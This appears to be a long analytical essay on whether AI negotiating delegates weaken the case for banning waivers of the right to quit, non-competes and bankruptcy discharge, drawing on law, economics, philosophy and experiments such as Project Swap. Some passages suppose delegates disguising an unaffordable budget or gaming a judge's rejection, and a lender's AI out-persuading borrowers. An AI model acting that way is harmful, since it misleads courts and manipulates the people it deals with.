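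Both delegates gave correct advice, and neither worker was outwitted. More skilled delegates would give the same advice, because under these rules each worker should waive any right worth less than 75, which is half the value of the job. In this race, workers therefore lose rights of moderate value and keep only those they value above almost everything else.

The waiver does less harm if it takes effect only for the person hired. When both workers waive, each then has an even chance of getting the job without the right or keeping the right without the job, which is worth 95 on average. That is better than 75 but worse than the 115 each would have had if neither could waive.

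An economist might object that applicants can also compete on pay. Skilled delegates could replace a wasteful waiver with a pay cut, just as they could replace the borrower's waiver of discharge with higher interest. If the waiver is worth 25 to the employer, the employer would prefer an offer to work for 30 less, and the pay cut would hurt the worker less than losing the right. Where pay is flexible, a ban on waivers might merely shift the competition to wages.

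But a minimum wage, a union agreement or a company's pay scale often leaves little room to negotiate pay, and then a waiver of the right to quit is one of the few things an applicant can offer. Even where applicants could accept lower pay instead, that option would not protect the right if the employer valued the waiver more than the worker valued the right. A single applicant could at least demand compensation for the waiver, but two applicants who both need the job may give up the right for nothing.

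### Contracts that do harm in large numbers

Someone might reply that losing a job to a keener rival is ordinary competition, and that the law does not protect workers from rivals who offer to start at dawn. This reply relies on the principle of free contract, under which a government should not stop adults from making a voluntary agreement that does no harm to others. Many economists think this principle follows from the Pareto principle, which favours any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) looks for cases in which a government may override free contract while still judging outcomes by the Pareto principle.

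One of Basu's examples, from a 2003 paper whose abstract appears on a World Bank blog, is a firm known for sexually harassing its employees. If someone who knows this takes a job there, both she and the firm seem to be better off in their own judgment. One such contract has almost no effect on anyone else. But if the law allows all such contracts, many firms may offer them, leaving workers who refuse to accept harassment with fewer jobs to choose from and lower wages. Basu (2003) calls this the large numbers problem in a lecture that also discusses forced labour.

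One worker who promises to stay in a job for ten years hardly changes the labour market. But if half the workers in a town make that promise, their employers have less reason to treat them well, and the other employers can offer worse conditions and still find staff. Justice Jackson described this harm to competing workers. An AI negotiator acting for one worker would be right to ignore it, because that worker's promise has so little effect on the town.

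The argument needs a limit, because almost any popular contract changes prices for other people. Rents rise when thousands of families move to a city, but few people would ban moving. In the case of harassment, Basu answers that some preferences are special, and that nobody should have to accept lower pay for wanting to be free of harassment. The wish to be free to leave an employer seems a good candidate for the same protection, but that is a moral judgement, which the mathematics of the race can't justify. Someone who sees the right to quit as a perk, like a company car, won't object if people who insist on it earn a little less.

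### Could the delegates agree never to waive?

Two delegates could try to stop the waiver race by agreeing that neither client will waive. Each worker would then expect 115 instead of 75. Skill helps here because good delegates should recognise the problem quickly and could exchange promises in seconds.

Keeping the promises is harder, since a worker who breaks the agreement gets 150. Repetition helps. Suppose the same two workers compete for a series of similar jobs, each with its own right to quit, and the first breach ends their cooperation for good. Breaking the agreement gains a worker 35 now and costs her 40 in every later contest. If p is the chance that another contest will follow each one, the agreement holds when

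35 ≤ 40p / (1 − p)

which means that p must be at least about 47%. Two actors who audition for the same parts every month might meet that condition. Most applicants never meet the same rival again.

The company that supplies the delegates does face the same situation repeatedly. It could refuse to let any of its delegates sign away a worker's right to quit, and if it represented nearly every worker in a trade, employers would have to hire workers who kept that right. But an applicant who used another company's delegate, or none, could still waive the right and take the job. The more workers kept the right, the more noticeable and attractive to employers an outsider's waiver would be.

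A binding agreement among workers not to sell the right to quit would also be a self-binding contract, because each worker would give up her freedom to sell the right later. If courts enforced it, they would prevent workers from selling the right, much as the present ban does, but only those who had joined. Without enforcement, the agreement would depend on goodwill.

Employers could respond by making applicants promise not to join. They did this with unions in the early twentieth century through yellow-dog contracts, in which workers agreed not to belong to one. A worker who needed a job had good reason to sign. Congress made these promises unenforceable in the federal courts in 1932, so American workers needed one limit on self-binding to organise for better terms.

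Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law exempts ordinary union activity, but the exemption is much less secure for independent contractors and for unions that combine with outside businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court appointments to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. If freelancers' delegates all refused the same term, the freelancers and the company that ran the delegates could face a similar claim. Federal authorities sued the software company RealPage in 2024, arguing that landlords who used its rent recommendations were coordinating their prices. A court might treat workers more gently than landlords, but a statute that bans the waiver gives every worker the benefit of such an agreement without requiring the delegates to coordinate.

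### What non-compete clauses show

Almost nobody in the United States now signs a contract to work off a debt under threat of jail, so modern evidence has to come from milder restrictions. The closest widespread example is the non-compete clause, which leaves an employee free to quit, although the only job worth quitting for may be with a rival she cannot join. This is similar to the remedy against the opera singer in Lumley, but applied to ordinary workers.

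Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed 11,505 American workers for "Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force" (2021). About 18% currently had a non-compete, and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only about 10% of those who signed had negotiated over it. Roughly a third saw the clause only after they had accepted the job, by which time many had presumably turned down other offers. Non-competes were also common in states whose courts would not enforce them.

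Delegates could improve these figures a good deal by asking for the whole contract before the client accepts the job, demanding something in return for the clause, and telling her if it is void. Workers who learned of the clause before accepting had better pay and training than workers without one, while those who learned later did comparatively badly. Early notice may have let workers bargain, but better employers may also be more open about their terms.

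The effects on other workers are harder for delegates to deal with. In "Mobility Constraint Externalities" (2019), Starr, Justin Frake and Rajshree Agarwal found that in American labour markets where non-competes were common and courts readily enforced them, workers who had not signed one also received fewer job offers and lower wages. Basu's argument would predict roughly this, but the markets may have differed in other ways that explain the result. Better evidence comes from Oregon, which stopped enforcing most non-competes for low-wage workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Starr estimated that the change raised hourly workers' pay by 2 to 3% on average, an average that includes the many who had never signed a non-compete.

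Employers also have a serious case for non-compete clauses. A firm might decide against spending a year training an engineer, or showing her its plans, if she could take the benefit to a competitor a month later. A well-advised engineer might rightly accept a one-year restriction in exchange for the training. Non-competes therefore support a narrower conclusion than Bailey's case does, since advice could fix many of the contracts but people who never signed them would still need some other protection.

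American law is divided on how much to protect workers from non-competes. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule banning nearly all of them. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the agency dropped its appeal and began challenging particular employers instead, which left regulation mainly to the states. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma void almost all non-competes. Most other states enforce those they consider reasonable, and several exempt low-paid workers.

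Florida moved in the opposite direction in 2025, with a law that supports non-competes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. The employer must tell the worker in writing that she may consult a lawyer and must give her at least seven days to consider the offer. The law relies on advice instead of protection, but it does not require the worker to see a lawyer. The advice condition would mean more if every applicant had an AI delegate, but the advice would still not give a second applicant any reason to refuse a clause that the first had accepted.

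### Mill and Nozick on selling oneself

The philosophical dispute usually concerns the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we let a man make his own decisions because his liberty matters. If he sells himself as a slave, he gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decision to him. Mill concluded that a principle of freedom cannot require us to let someone give up his freedom.

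Equally skilled AI negotiators would not affect Mill's argument against letting a man sell himself into slavery. Mill did not assume that the man was tired, ignorant or poorly paid, and a better price would not meet his objection. The argument's weakness is that it does not establish how much freedom a person may sign away. A man who signs on for five years at sea also freely gives up much of his liberty, and most people would let him. Mill saw that his reasoning applied beyond slavery, and he discussed with some sympathy Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time.

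Mill gave a different reason in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but that this presumption is weaker when they make an irrevocable decision about the distant future, because they have no experience of it. A delegate could supply some of the missing information. If it had followed 10,000 ten-year contracts, it could warn a client that half of the people who signed wanted to leave by the third year. It could not tell her which half she would be in, but she would still know far more than the person Mill described. His objection would be somewhat weaker for her, and weakest for commitments short and common enough to leave good records.

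Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. In his theory, people own themselves, and others may not interfere with what they voluntarily do with their own property or person. He held that poverty does not make a choice involuntary as long as the people whose actions limited the options acted within their rights. Under that condition, a worker whose only offer is terrible still accepts it voluntarily.

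AI delegates also make little difference to Nozick's argument. They would help expose fraud, which he already condemned, but he did not think less skilled bargainers had a claim to protection. Someone who accepts his premises should oppose the ban on selling the right to quit whether or not anyone has an AI delegate.

Nozick added that a free system would also let a person commit himself permanently never to make such a sale. The two applicants could escape the waiver race this way only if both renounced the power to waive before meeting the employer. A worker who did this alone would get 40 while her rival took the job, and Nozick's theory gives her no right to insist that the rival do the same.

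Matched delegates matter most to people whose views fall between these two positions. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg held that the state should generally respect a fully voluntary choice, even a very harmful one. But he thought it could refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because a choice so strange is probably not fully voluntary and the state has no easy and reliable way to find out. A loyal delegate that had questioned its client for weeks and kept an honest record would supply some of the evidence the state lacks. That might be enough to answer Feinberg's objection for a two-year promise to stay in a job. For slavery, the evidence would have to be almost perfect, because a person the delegate had misjudged could not get out.

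## How bankruptcy discharge protects later selves and third parties

American borrowers cannot sign away the right to a bankruptcy discharge when they take out a loan, just as workers cannot sign away the right to quit. In Chapter 7, the simplest form of personal bankruptcy, a trustee sells whatever property the law does not exempt and pays the creditors. *Changing Definitions of Fresh Start in U.S. Bankruptcy Law* (Whitford, 1997) explains that creditors cannot then pursue property the debtor acquires later, so she keeps the wages she earns afterward. Some debts survive, including child support and debts incurred by fraud.

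A promise to give up the right to discharge debts in bankruptcy is unenforceable even when good lawyers negotiate it. In *In re Aiping Huang* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a settlement that law firms had negotiated for both sides. Bank of China had sued Aiping Huang, two relatives and three companies over unpaid loans, alleging fraud among other things. In June 1997 the parties signed an 18-page agreement to a judgment of about $47.7 million against the defendants, who promised never to file for bankruptcy and agreed that no bankruptcy could discharge the debt. A judge approved the settlement, but fourteen months later Huang filed for bankruptcy.

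The same judge held that these promises were unenforceable. The bank did not appeal that point, but the Ninth Circuit agreed with him, because otherwise "astute creditors would routinely require their debtors to waive". It relied on the Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *Hayhoe v. Cole* (1998), which also refused to enforce a waiver signed before bankruptcy. Lawyers had helped to make Overmyer's waiver of a hearing enforceable, but they could not do the same for a waiver of bankruptcy. Equally skilled delegates would not remove the court's concern about what lenders would demand from other borrowers.

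Huang's lawyers may still have helped her. The settlement contained no mention of fraud, and the court thought the omission looked deliberate. The debt might have survived bankruptcy if she had admitted fraud, but without an admission the bank still had to prove fraud.

### Giving up discharge after filing

Once a Chapter 7 case has begun, a debtor can waive discharge by signing a written waiver, if the court approves it. The waiver covers every debt she had when she filed (Bartell 2022, *Waiver of Discharge*). The trustee can still sell her property, and she cannot discharge those debts in most later bankruptcies either.

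By this stage the debtor knows what she owes and has already run into trouble, so she can judge the value of discharge much better than when she borrowed. She still has little apparent reason to give it up. Bartell found only 187 cases filed in 2019 in which debtors had submitted a waiver or agreed to a denial of discharge. About 466,000 nonbusiness Chapter 7 cases were filed that year. Most of the debtors Bartell found were settling an actual or threatened lawsuit, usually by the trustee, to deny them a discharge for misconduct. They often could not afford to defend themselves and feared criminal prosecution, mostly without cause.

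Bartell concludes that these waivers are never truly voluntary. That goes a little far, since a debtor who has hidden a boat from the trustee may be wise to settle. But a cheap, competent delegate could reduce the problems she describes by explaining that prosecution was unlikely and helping to prepare a defence.

Courts must approve a debtor's waiver of discharge, but judges provide less protection than this requirement suggests. Baird (2006), in *Discharge, Waiver, and the Behavioral Undercurrents of Debtor-Creditor Law*, wrote that there was a strong presumption against finding such a waiver informed, but Bartell reports that most courts approve one if nobody objects. She wants judges to ask whether the waiver is in the debtor's best interests, which would stop some waivers that the debtor fully understands.

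### Jackson's three reasons

Thomas Jackson's "The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law" (1985) is the standard defence of a discharge that nobody can waive in advance. Jackson argued that people borrow on impulse, that they underestimate the risks, and that their ruin harms their families and the public. If every borrower had a perfect AI negotiator, as skilled as the lender's, it would address some of these problems much more fully than others.

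It would help most with underestimated risk. Baird points out that borrowers may see that each possible misfortune is unlikely without noticing that at least one of them is fairly likely. Suppose a borrower faces a 2% chance each year of losing her job, and the same chance of serious illness, divorce and a costly lawsuit. If these risks are independent, the chance that she avoids all four throughout a five-year loan is

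0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

so she has about a one-in-three chance of at least one. A delegate could do this sum for her and adjust it for her job and health. It could then advise her to borrow less, or to keep her right to discharge unless the lender paid properly for it. Some clients would hear "one in three" and assume that they belonged to the other two-thirds, but ignorance would be a much weaker reason for the ban.

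Parliament introduced bankruptcy discharge in 1705 to make bankrupt merchants reveal their assets. Those who cooperated could be released from their debts, while those who did not faced the death penalty. Discharge later served as insurance against misfortunes such as a shipwreck. Modern American law also protects honest people whose own bad decisions ruined them. Baird argues that if discharge were only insurance against bad luck, we would expect the law to let borrowers waive it. The ban on waivers makes sense because the poor judgement that gets someone into debt may also lead her to sign one.

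Baird adds that the law sometimes lets people give up a similar protection if it can make them stop and think. A borrower can use her wedding ring as security for an ordinary loan only by taking it off and handing it to a pawnbroker. Nobody has found an equivalent for credit cards, which create a new debt with every purchase. Baird's account therefore supports replacing the ban more than Jackson's does, since an AI delegate could question its client before each purchase. But a delegate that arranged a loan in seconds could remove whatever pause remained, unless its designers made it wait.

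Impulse is harder to deal with because the borrower may already know everything the delegate could tell him. A man may expect to regret buying a motorbike on credit and still want it. His delegate can remind him of his other debts, but if it obeys him, he still gets the motorbike. If the law let borrowers waive discharge, a skilled delegate could even strengthen the temptation by getting him a larger loan in exchange for the waiver.

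### When present and later wishes conflict

The man could prepare for this by telling his delegate in January never to waive discharge, whatever he says later. In June he sees the motorbike and orders the delegate to sign. If the delegate obeys the June instruction, the January one has achieved little. If it obeys the January instruction and he cannot dismiss it, he has made another self-binding contract, this time with his delegate. The delegate could instead predict what he will want in ten years, but it would then override both instructions based on its own forecast.

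Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to doubt that the delegate should always protect the later self. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document making the gift, which only his wife can revoke, and gets her to promise to refuse if he later changes his mind. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. The older man is not obviously wiser than the younger one, and Parfit thought she could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, even though the older man was asking her to break it.

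The young Russian gives up his future wealth to help other people, whereas the man who borrows to buy a motorbike enjoys it now and leaves his later self with the debt. This is a good reason for the law to protect the later self from debt, but it does not apply to every loan. A woman who borrows at 25 to train as a nurse may make her older self much better off. American law makes most student loans hard to discharge. Baird can accept this for full-time college, which people usually choose with care, but he is more doubtful about short courses that students can start without changing much in their lives.

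Discharge also reduces the harm an AI negotiator can do if it is wrong about whom to obey. When its client borrows, the negotiator cannot sign away the protection of her future wages, whichever instruction it follows.

### People outside the loan

A loyal delegate has no mandate to protect outsiders, even if it can predict the harm to them exactly. Suppose that waiving discharge would leave a borrower 200 better off on average, after allowing for the chance of ruin, and would not hurt the lender. The waiver also creates a one-in-ten chance that the public will have to spend 4,000 supporting her family, an average cost of 400. Both delegates should advise signing, although the borrower, lender and public together lose 200 on average. The borrower's delegate might even count the public support as a reason to sign, because it makes failure less painful for her.

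Jackson thought welfare programmes gave people a reason to take too much risk with borrowed money. Discharge moves part of the cost of that risk back to lenders, who can check on borrowers or refuse to lend. This is his strongest argument if every delegate is perfect, because it does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that debt relief benefits people other than the debtor. Will Dobbie and Jae Song's "Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes" (2015) compared people whose cases went by chance to lenient or strict bankruptcy judges. Protection under Chapter 13, in which debtors follow a repayment plan, raised their annual earnings by about $5,600 and lowered their five-year mortality rate by 1.2 percentage points. The state presumably collected more tax and paid less in benefits as a result. But the study does not measure the effects of a waiver, and Chapter 13 works differently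 from an immediate discharge.

Some third parties lose from discharge. An unpaid plumber may be less able to bear the loss than a bank, and probably never charged the debtor extra for the risk. The law protects a few of these third parties by excluding debts like child support from discharge.

Small businesses provide another reason for discharge that does not depend on bad judgement. In the model in *Bankruptcy and Entrepreneurship* (2004), an owner has a reason to make the business succeed only if their stake in it is large enough. Reducing the owner's debts would create that stake, but the bank forgives too little because it cannot capture the gains. Discharge forces the bank to forgive more, which raises total gains. Even a brilliant negotiator would struggle to persuade the bank to give up money for benefits that go to someone else.

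### Reviving a debt to keep a car

American bankruptcy law sometimes requires a lawyer to consider people other than the client. After filing for bankruptcy, a debtor can sign a reaffirmation agreement to remain personally liable for a particular debt. If a lawyer represented her in the negotiations, the lawyer must certify that the agreement does not cause undue hardship to her or her dependants.

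Most of the interest in these agreements concerns cars. Credit Slips' *Driven to Bankruptcy* (2019) reports that people who had filed over the previous ten years owned 16.4 million cars, and that most wanted to keep them. Discharge cancels the owner's personal debt, but the lender can still repossess the car. Moren (2013), in *Debtor's Dilemma*, describes the owner's three statutory choices. Suppose she owes $12,000 on a car worth $8,000:

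- She can surrender the car and owe nothing more.
- She can redeem it by paying its $8,000 value at once, which few bankrupt people can afford.
- She can reaffirm the loan and keep the car while she pays the full $12,000.

Reaffirming a car loan is risky for a debtor because she remains personally liable for it after bankruptcy. If she stops paying when she still owes $10,000 and the lender sells the car for $6,000, she owes the remaining $4,000. She cannot get another Chapter 7 discharge in a case filed within eight years of the first.

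The lawyer must also certify that the agreement is informed and voluntary, and that the debtor has been told what would happen if she defaulted. Under the statute, reproduced by Justia, she can cancel the agreement until the discharge or until sixty days after it is filed with the court, whichever is later. A debtor who negotiated without a lawyer must appear before a judge.

A Department of Justice paper explains that the 1978 law required a judge to hold a hearing on every reaffirmation agreement and decide whether it was in the debtor's best interest. In 1984 Congress allowed a certificate from the debtor's lawyer to replace many of these hearings. The paper calls the lawyer's roles contradictory. A client may be desperate to keep the car she drives to work, but her own lawyer may have to refuse the certificate she needs.

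### How well the lawyer's certificate works

Research on reaffirmation goes back to Culhane and White's *Debt after discharge* (1999), which sampled 1,043 Chapter 7 cases filed in seven districts in 1995. Moren calculates from their figures that debtors owed an average of about $4,890 on vehicle loans. Culhane and White also reported a car-industry executive's statement that new-car borrowers owed about $4,000 more than their cars were worth when they filed. A debtor who reaffirmed such a loan took on thousands of dollars of debt that bankruptcy would have erased. However, one executive's statement is weak evidence, and a car that gets someone to work may be worth more to her than its price.

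A certificate also offers no protection if the creditor never files the agreement with the court. In the 1990s Sears got many bankrupt customers to agree to keep paying their debts, but didn't file the agreements. A Sears subsidiary pleaded guilty to bankruptcy fraud in 1999 and paid a $60 million fine. In 1997 a national commission considered recommending a ban on reaffirmation, but after hearing from lenders and others, it recommended limits instead.

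Recent official figures suggest that local practice matters a great deal. These numbers for 2025 come from the U.S. Courts' *BAPCPA Table 4*, which covers nonbusiness Chapter 7 cases that ended during the year:

| District | Cases | Cases with a reaffirmation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 395 | 161 | 41% |
| Massachusetts | 3,161 | 82 | 3% |
| Northern New York | 2,949 | 1,213 | 41% |
| Western New York | 1,597 | 42 | 3% |

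The U.S. Courts' *BAPCPA Table 4* for 2024 shows a similar gap in New York, with 43% in the northern district and 4% in the western one. Differences in how much debtors need cars probably don't explain it. Lenders in some places may let debtors keep paying without a new agreement, and judges and lawyers may have different habits. The figures don't measure how many debtors later suffered hardship, but it is hard to believe that the same careful test of each debtor's budget produced such different results.

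Individual cases show how the check can fail. In 2020 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California examined a car loan that a debtor named Anzaldo wanted to reaffirm. Her lawyer had certified the agreement, but her budget showed a small surplus only because it greatly understated her expenses. The agreement also concealed that she owed more than the car was worth. In *In re Minardi*, a lawyer explained the consequences of reaffirming a truck loan but did not certify the agreement, because he had not helped negotiate it, so the decision went to the judge.

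An AI system could easily compare a debtor's budget with a year of bank statements, and might have found Anzaldo's missing expenses in seconds. But a delegate that simply served a client who wanted her car could be equally good at making the budget look affordable. Whoever checks the budget must refuse to certify a false one, even if the client insists.

A debtor can end up better off when a judge rejects her reaffirmation agreement. Moren explains that after changes to the law in 2005, some courts prevented lenders from repossessing a car after a judge had rejected the agreement. The debtor could keep the car while she made her payments, and she would owe nothing further if she later lost it. A clever delegate might therefore propose an agreement hoping the judge would reject it. Moren would abolish reaffirmation and give debtors this arrangement as a right, which would improve their fallback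 without negotiation.

### The price of credit and better-advised debtors

Discharge costs lenders a great deal, and other borrowers pay for some of it. Indarte estimates that bankruptcy relieves American households of $189 billion in debt in a typical year, more than unemployment benefits paid out at their 2010 peak.

The best evidence on interest rates comes from the 2005 reform, which made bankruptcy harder and more expensive to use. In "The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform" (2021), Tal Gross and colleagues compared groups of borrowers whose risk of filing had fallen by different amounts, and estimated that credit card companies passed on 60 to 75% of their savings through lower interest rates. An earlier version of the paper found that rates fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each percentage-point drop in the risk of filing. The reform also made uninsured hospital patients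 70% less likely to get relief through bankruptcy. Borrowers therefore got cheaper credit partly by losing protection against a risk they tend to underestimate.

Protecting debtors may hurt poorer borrowers most. In "Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Supply and Demand" (1997), Reint Gropp, John Karl Scholz and Michelle White compared states that let bankrupt people keep different amounts of property. In states that let bankrupt people keep more, households with few assets had less access to credit and seemed to pay more for car loans, while households with many assets borrowed more. The study concerns exempt property rather than the ban on waiving discharge, but it suggests that protecting debtors can harm people who never go bankrupt.

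AI delegates could increase these costs by helping more people use discharge well. White estimated in 1998 that at least 15% of American households would gain financially from filing, although only about 1% filed each year. Many people who do file wait too long. Naked Capitalism's *Life in the Sweatbox* (2018) describes a survey in which a third of bankrupt people had struggled with debt for more than five years. Those who had struggled for more than two years reported losing homes and going without food or healthcare, and they were still ashamed to file. A good delegate would have told many of them to file earlier, and some of the extra cost to lenders would be worth it.

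AI delegates would also advise people who were not desperate. White (2006), in *Abuse or Protection?*, distinguishes over-optimistic debtors, who may borrow in the hope of an unlikely promotion, from opportunistic ones, who she thought had little to fear from the 2005 reform. Delegates would presumably reduce the number of optimists and increase the number of opportunists. Opportunism seems fairly uncommon today. Indarte estimates that 83% of the effect of dischargeable debt on filing comes from households' need for cash, and the rest from the financial incentive to escape debt. But those households had no delegate checking every month whether bankruptcy would leave them better off.

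If delegates persuaded an extra 1% of cardholders to file each year, and the estimate from the 2005 reform also held in reverse, a household with a $5,000 balance would pay roughly $35 to $45 more in interest annually. That would give careful borrowers a stronger reason to want to waive discharge in exchange for a lower rate. Congress could limit the cost without letting anyone sign away discharge in a loan contract, by tightening the means test that already keeps many higher earners out of Chapter 7.

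## How well AI delegates knew their clients in Project Swap

An AI delegate that advises a borrower whether to keep or give up her right to discharge has to know what she cares about. It may calculate her risk of ruin correctly and still not know whether she cares more about cheap credit now or security in ten years. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well AI delegates understood their clients in a much easier case, choosing a book to read over the summer.

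### The book market

Anthropic employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor, where it advertised the book, haggled and arranged swaps with the other agents. Realtid reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked.

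The participants ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's. On average, the agent and its client favoured the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or roughly 27. An agent that ranked the books at random would have agreed with its client on half. Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, since many people find it hard to describe their taste in books. But an agent choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one about four times in ten.

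The agents were good at trading, but the market fell short of what it could have achieved. Anthropic attributes this mostly to what the agents did not know about their clients.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did only 0.02 better than cooperative ones. Agents that ran on Opus, a powerful model, did 0.12 better than those on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report. Realtid also puts the gain from the better model at six times the gain from ruthlessness. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, so their generosity seems to have done their clients little harm. A client with a weak model could not have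 made up the difference by telling it to be tough.

Those scores may overstate how much the clients gained. Clubic reports that the researchers based them on the ranking Claude drew up. If so, they measure how well an agent got what it believed its client wanted. Two rankings of ten books that agree on 61% of pairs typically have a correlation of about 0.3. If the score rises evenly with a book's rank, a gain of 0.12 on Claude's list would mean a gain of about 0.04 on the client's own.

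Project Swap was a friendly market. The participants worked for the company that made the agents, all the agents ran on that company's models, and everyone had brought a book they were happy to give away. Nobody needed a deal or had a reason to hide anything from their agent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how agents would bargain for a tenant facing eviction, but better evidence about misunderstanding, because the agents often misjudged their clients even though neither the clients nor the counterparts were trying to mislead them.

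### Good trades between misunderstood clients

Suppose Ana has a history of Rome and Ben has a crime novel. After a short chat with each client, Ana's delegate believes she would prefer the novel and Ben's believes he would prefer the history. The delegates swap the books within seconds. The trade is efficient according to the delegates' beliefs, meaning no other arrangement would help one client without hurting the other. But if both delegates are wrong, Ana and Ben have each given up the book they preferred.

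If each delegate is right 61% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both clients gain from 37% of such trades, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. If the delegates guessed at random, those figures would be 25%, 50% and 25%.

More bargaining skill would not improve these figures. The formula for dividing the gain from a deal assumes that each delegate already knows what the deal is worth to its client. Equally skilled delegates can prevent either client from taking advantage of the other and still fail to notice that the deal is bad for both. Skill can even make a misunderstanding more harmful, because a delegate that has misunderstood its client is more likely to get the wrong thing if it bargains well.

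This hardly matters with books, since Ana can give the novel to a friend. It mattered only slightly more in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier experiment in which an agent bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned. But Realtid lists pay negotiations among the tasks Anthropic has in mind for its agents. A delegate that misjudged how much its client valued being able to move away could commit her to a town for years, and she couldn't transfer that commitment to someone else.

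### The value of a way out

Economists have a precise account of why someone who is unsure should avoid choices that cannot be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early version in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), a paper on the development of natural areas. They showed that if a decision-maker may learn more later, losing the chance to act on what she learns is an added reason against an irreversible choice, even if she does not mind risk.

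The same reasoning applies to a delegate that is unsure what its client wants. Suppose a rural hospital offers a nurse £10,000 for an irrevocable promise to stay for five years. It would pay only £6,000 if she could leave whenever she liked by handing the money back. If she likes the place, she stays under either contract and keeps the bonus. If she doesn't, the irrevocable promise leaves her £30,000 worse off overall, while the other contract leaves her no better or worse off than before. If p is the chance that she will want to stay, the two contracts are worth on average

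10,000p − 30,000(1 − p) and 6,000p

| Chance that she will want to stay | Irrevocable promise | Promise with a way out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −£6,000 | £3,600 |
| 75% | £0 | £4,500 |
| 90% | £6,000 | £5,400 |
| 100% | £10,000 | £6,000 |

The delegate should recommend the irrevocable promise only if it is more than about 88% sure that the nurse will want to stay. A better negotiator might raise the £10,000 to £14,000, but if the delegate is only 60% sure, the nurse would still lose £2,000 on average by accepting. She would benefit more if the delegate found out that she had always hated small towns.

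A law against enforcing irrevocable promises helps when a delegate is surer than it should be. A delegate that knows it is only 60% sure will choose the contract with a way out by itself, so a supporter of the replacement argument can accept everything above and still see no need for a law. But suppose a delegate puts the chance at 90% when the true figure is 70%. It recommends the irrevocable promise, and the nurse loses £2,000 on average. With the law, if the hospital still offered the £6,000 contract, she would gain £4,200 on average, which is £6,200 better. A nurse whose delegate was rightly 90% sure would be £600 worse off under the law. On these figures, the law helps nurses on average if more than about one in eleven of these confident delegates is wrong by that much.

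That comparison depends on whether delegates know how limited their knowledge of their clients is. Checking a delegate's ranking against its client's does not measure this, because a delegate can get 61% of pairs right and be equally confident about all of them.

### Persuading the client directly

A counterpart that cannot outwit the delegate can try to persuade the client directly. A lender's AI system could write to the borrower, explain why a waiver of discharge makes sense for someone like her, and suggest that she tell her delegate to sign. The delegate's skill then helps her little unless she asks for its opinion. According to Clubic, Vaccaro, the Harvard researcher, told the Financial Times that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a human.

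Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the second ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

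| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

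Another experiment is closer to agreeing to a contract, because people were asked to give up money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

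This suggests that a delegate could usefully receive everything the counterpart sends and pass on a short summary when the client has time to think about it. But the slowed-down system was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and most borrowers never face a loan salesman that persuasive. The client can also still read the original messages whenever she likes.

People may be easier to persuade about a government policy than about their own future freedom. Participants also heard only one side in each conversation. A client with her own delegate could ask it to answer the lender's arguments, and if it were equally persuasive, the two might roughly cancel out. This is perhaps the best use of matched skill against this kind of pressure, but it works only if she consults the delegate before she agrees, and the lender has a strong incentive to hurry her. AI's advantage was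 also larger with people who knew less about the issue, and few borrowers know much about bankruptcy.

A law that makes the waiver unenforceable works even if she never consults anyone, because the lender then gains nothing by persuading her to sign.

### More time with the client, and the client's approval

The delegates in Project Swap had only five minutes to get to know their clients. An assistant that had handled a client's email and spending for three years would know far more about her, and it could ask for her approval before signing anything important. If the market fell short mainly for lack of information, as Anthropic's explanation suggests, more information should help. Another ten minutes of questions about books would probably have prevented many bad swaps.

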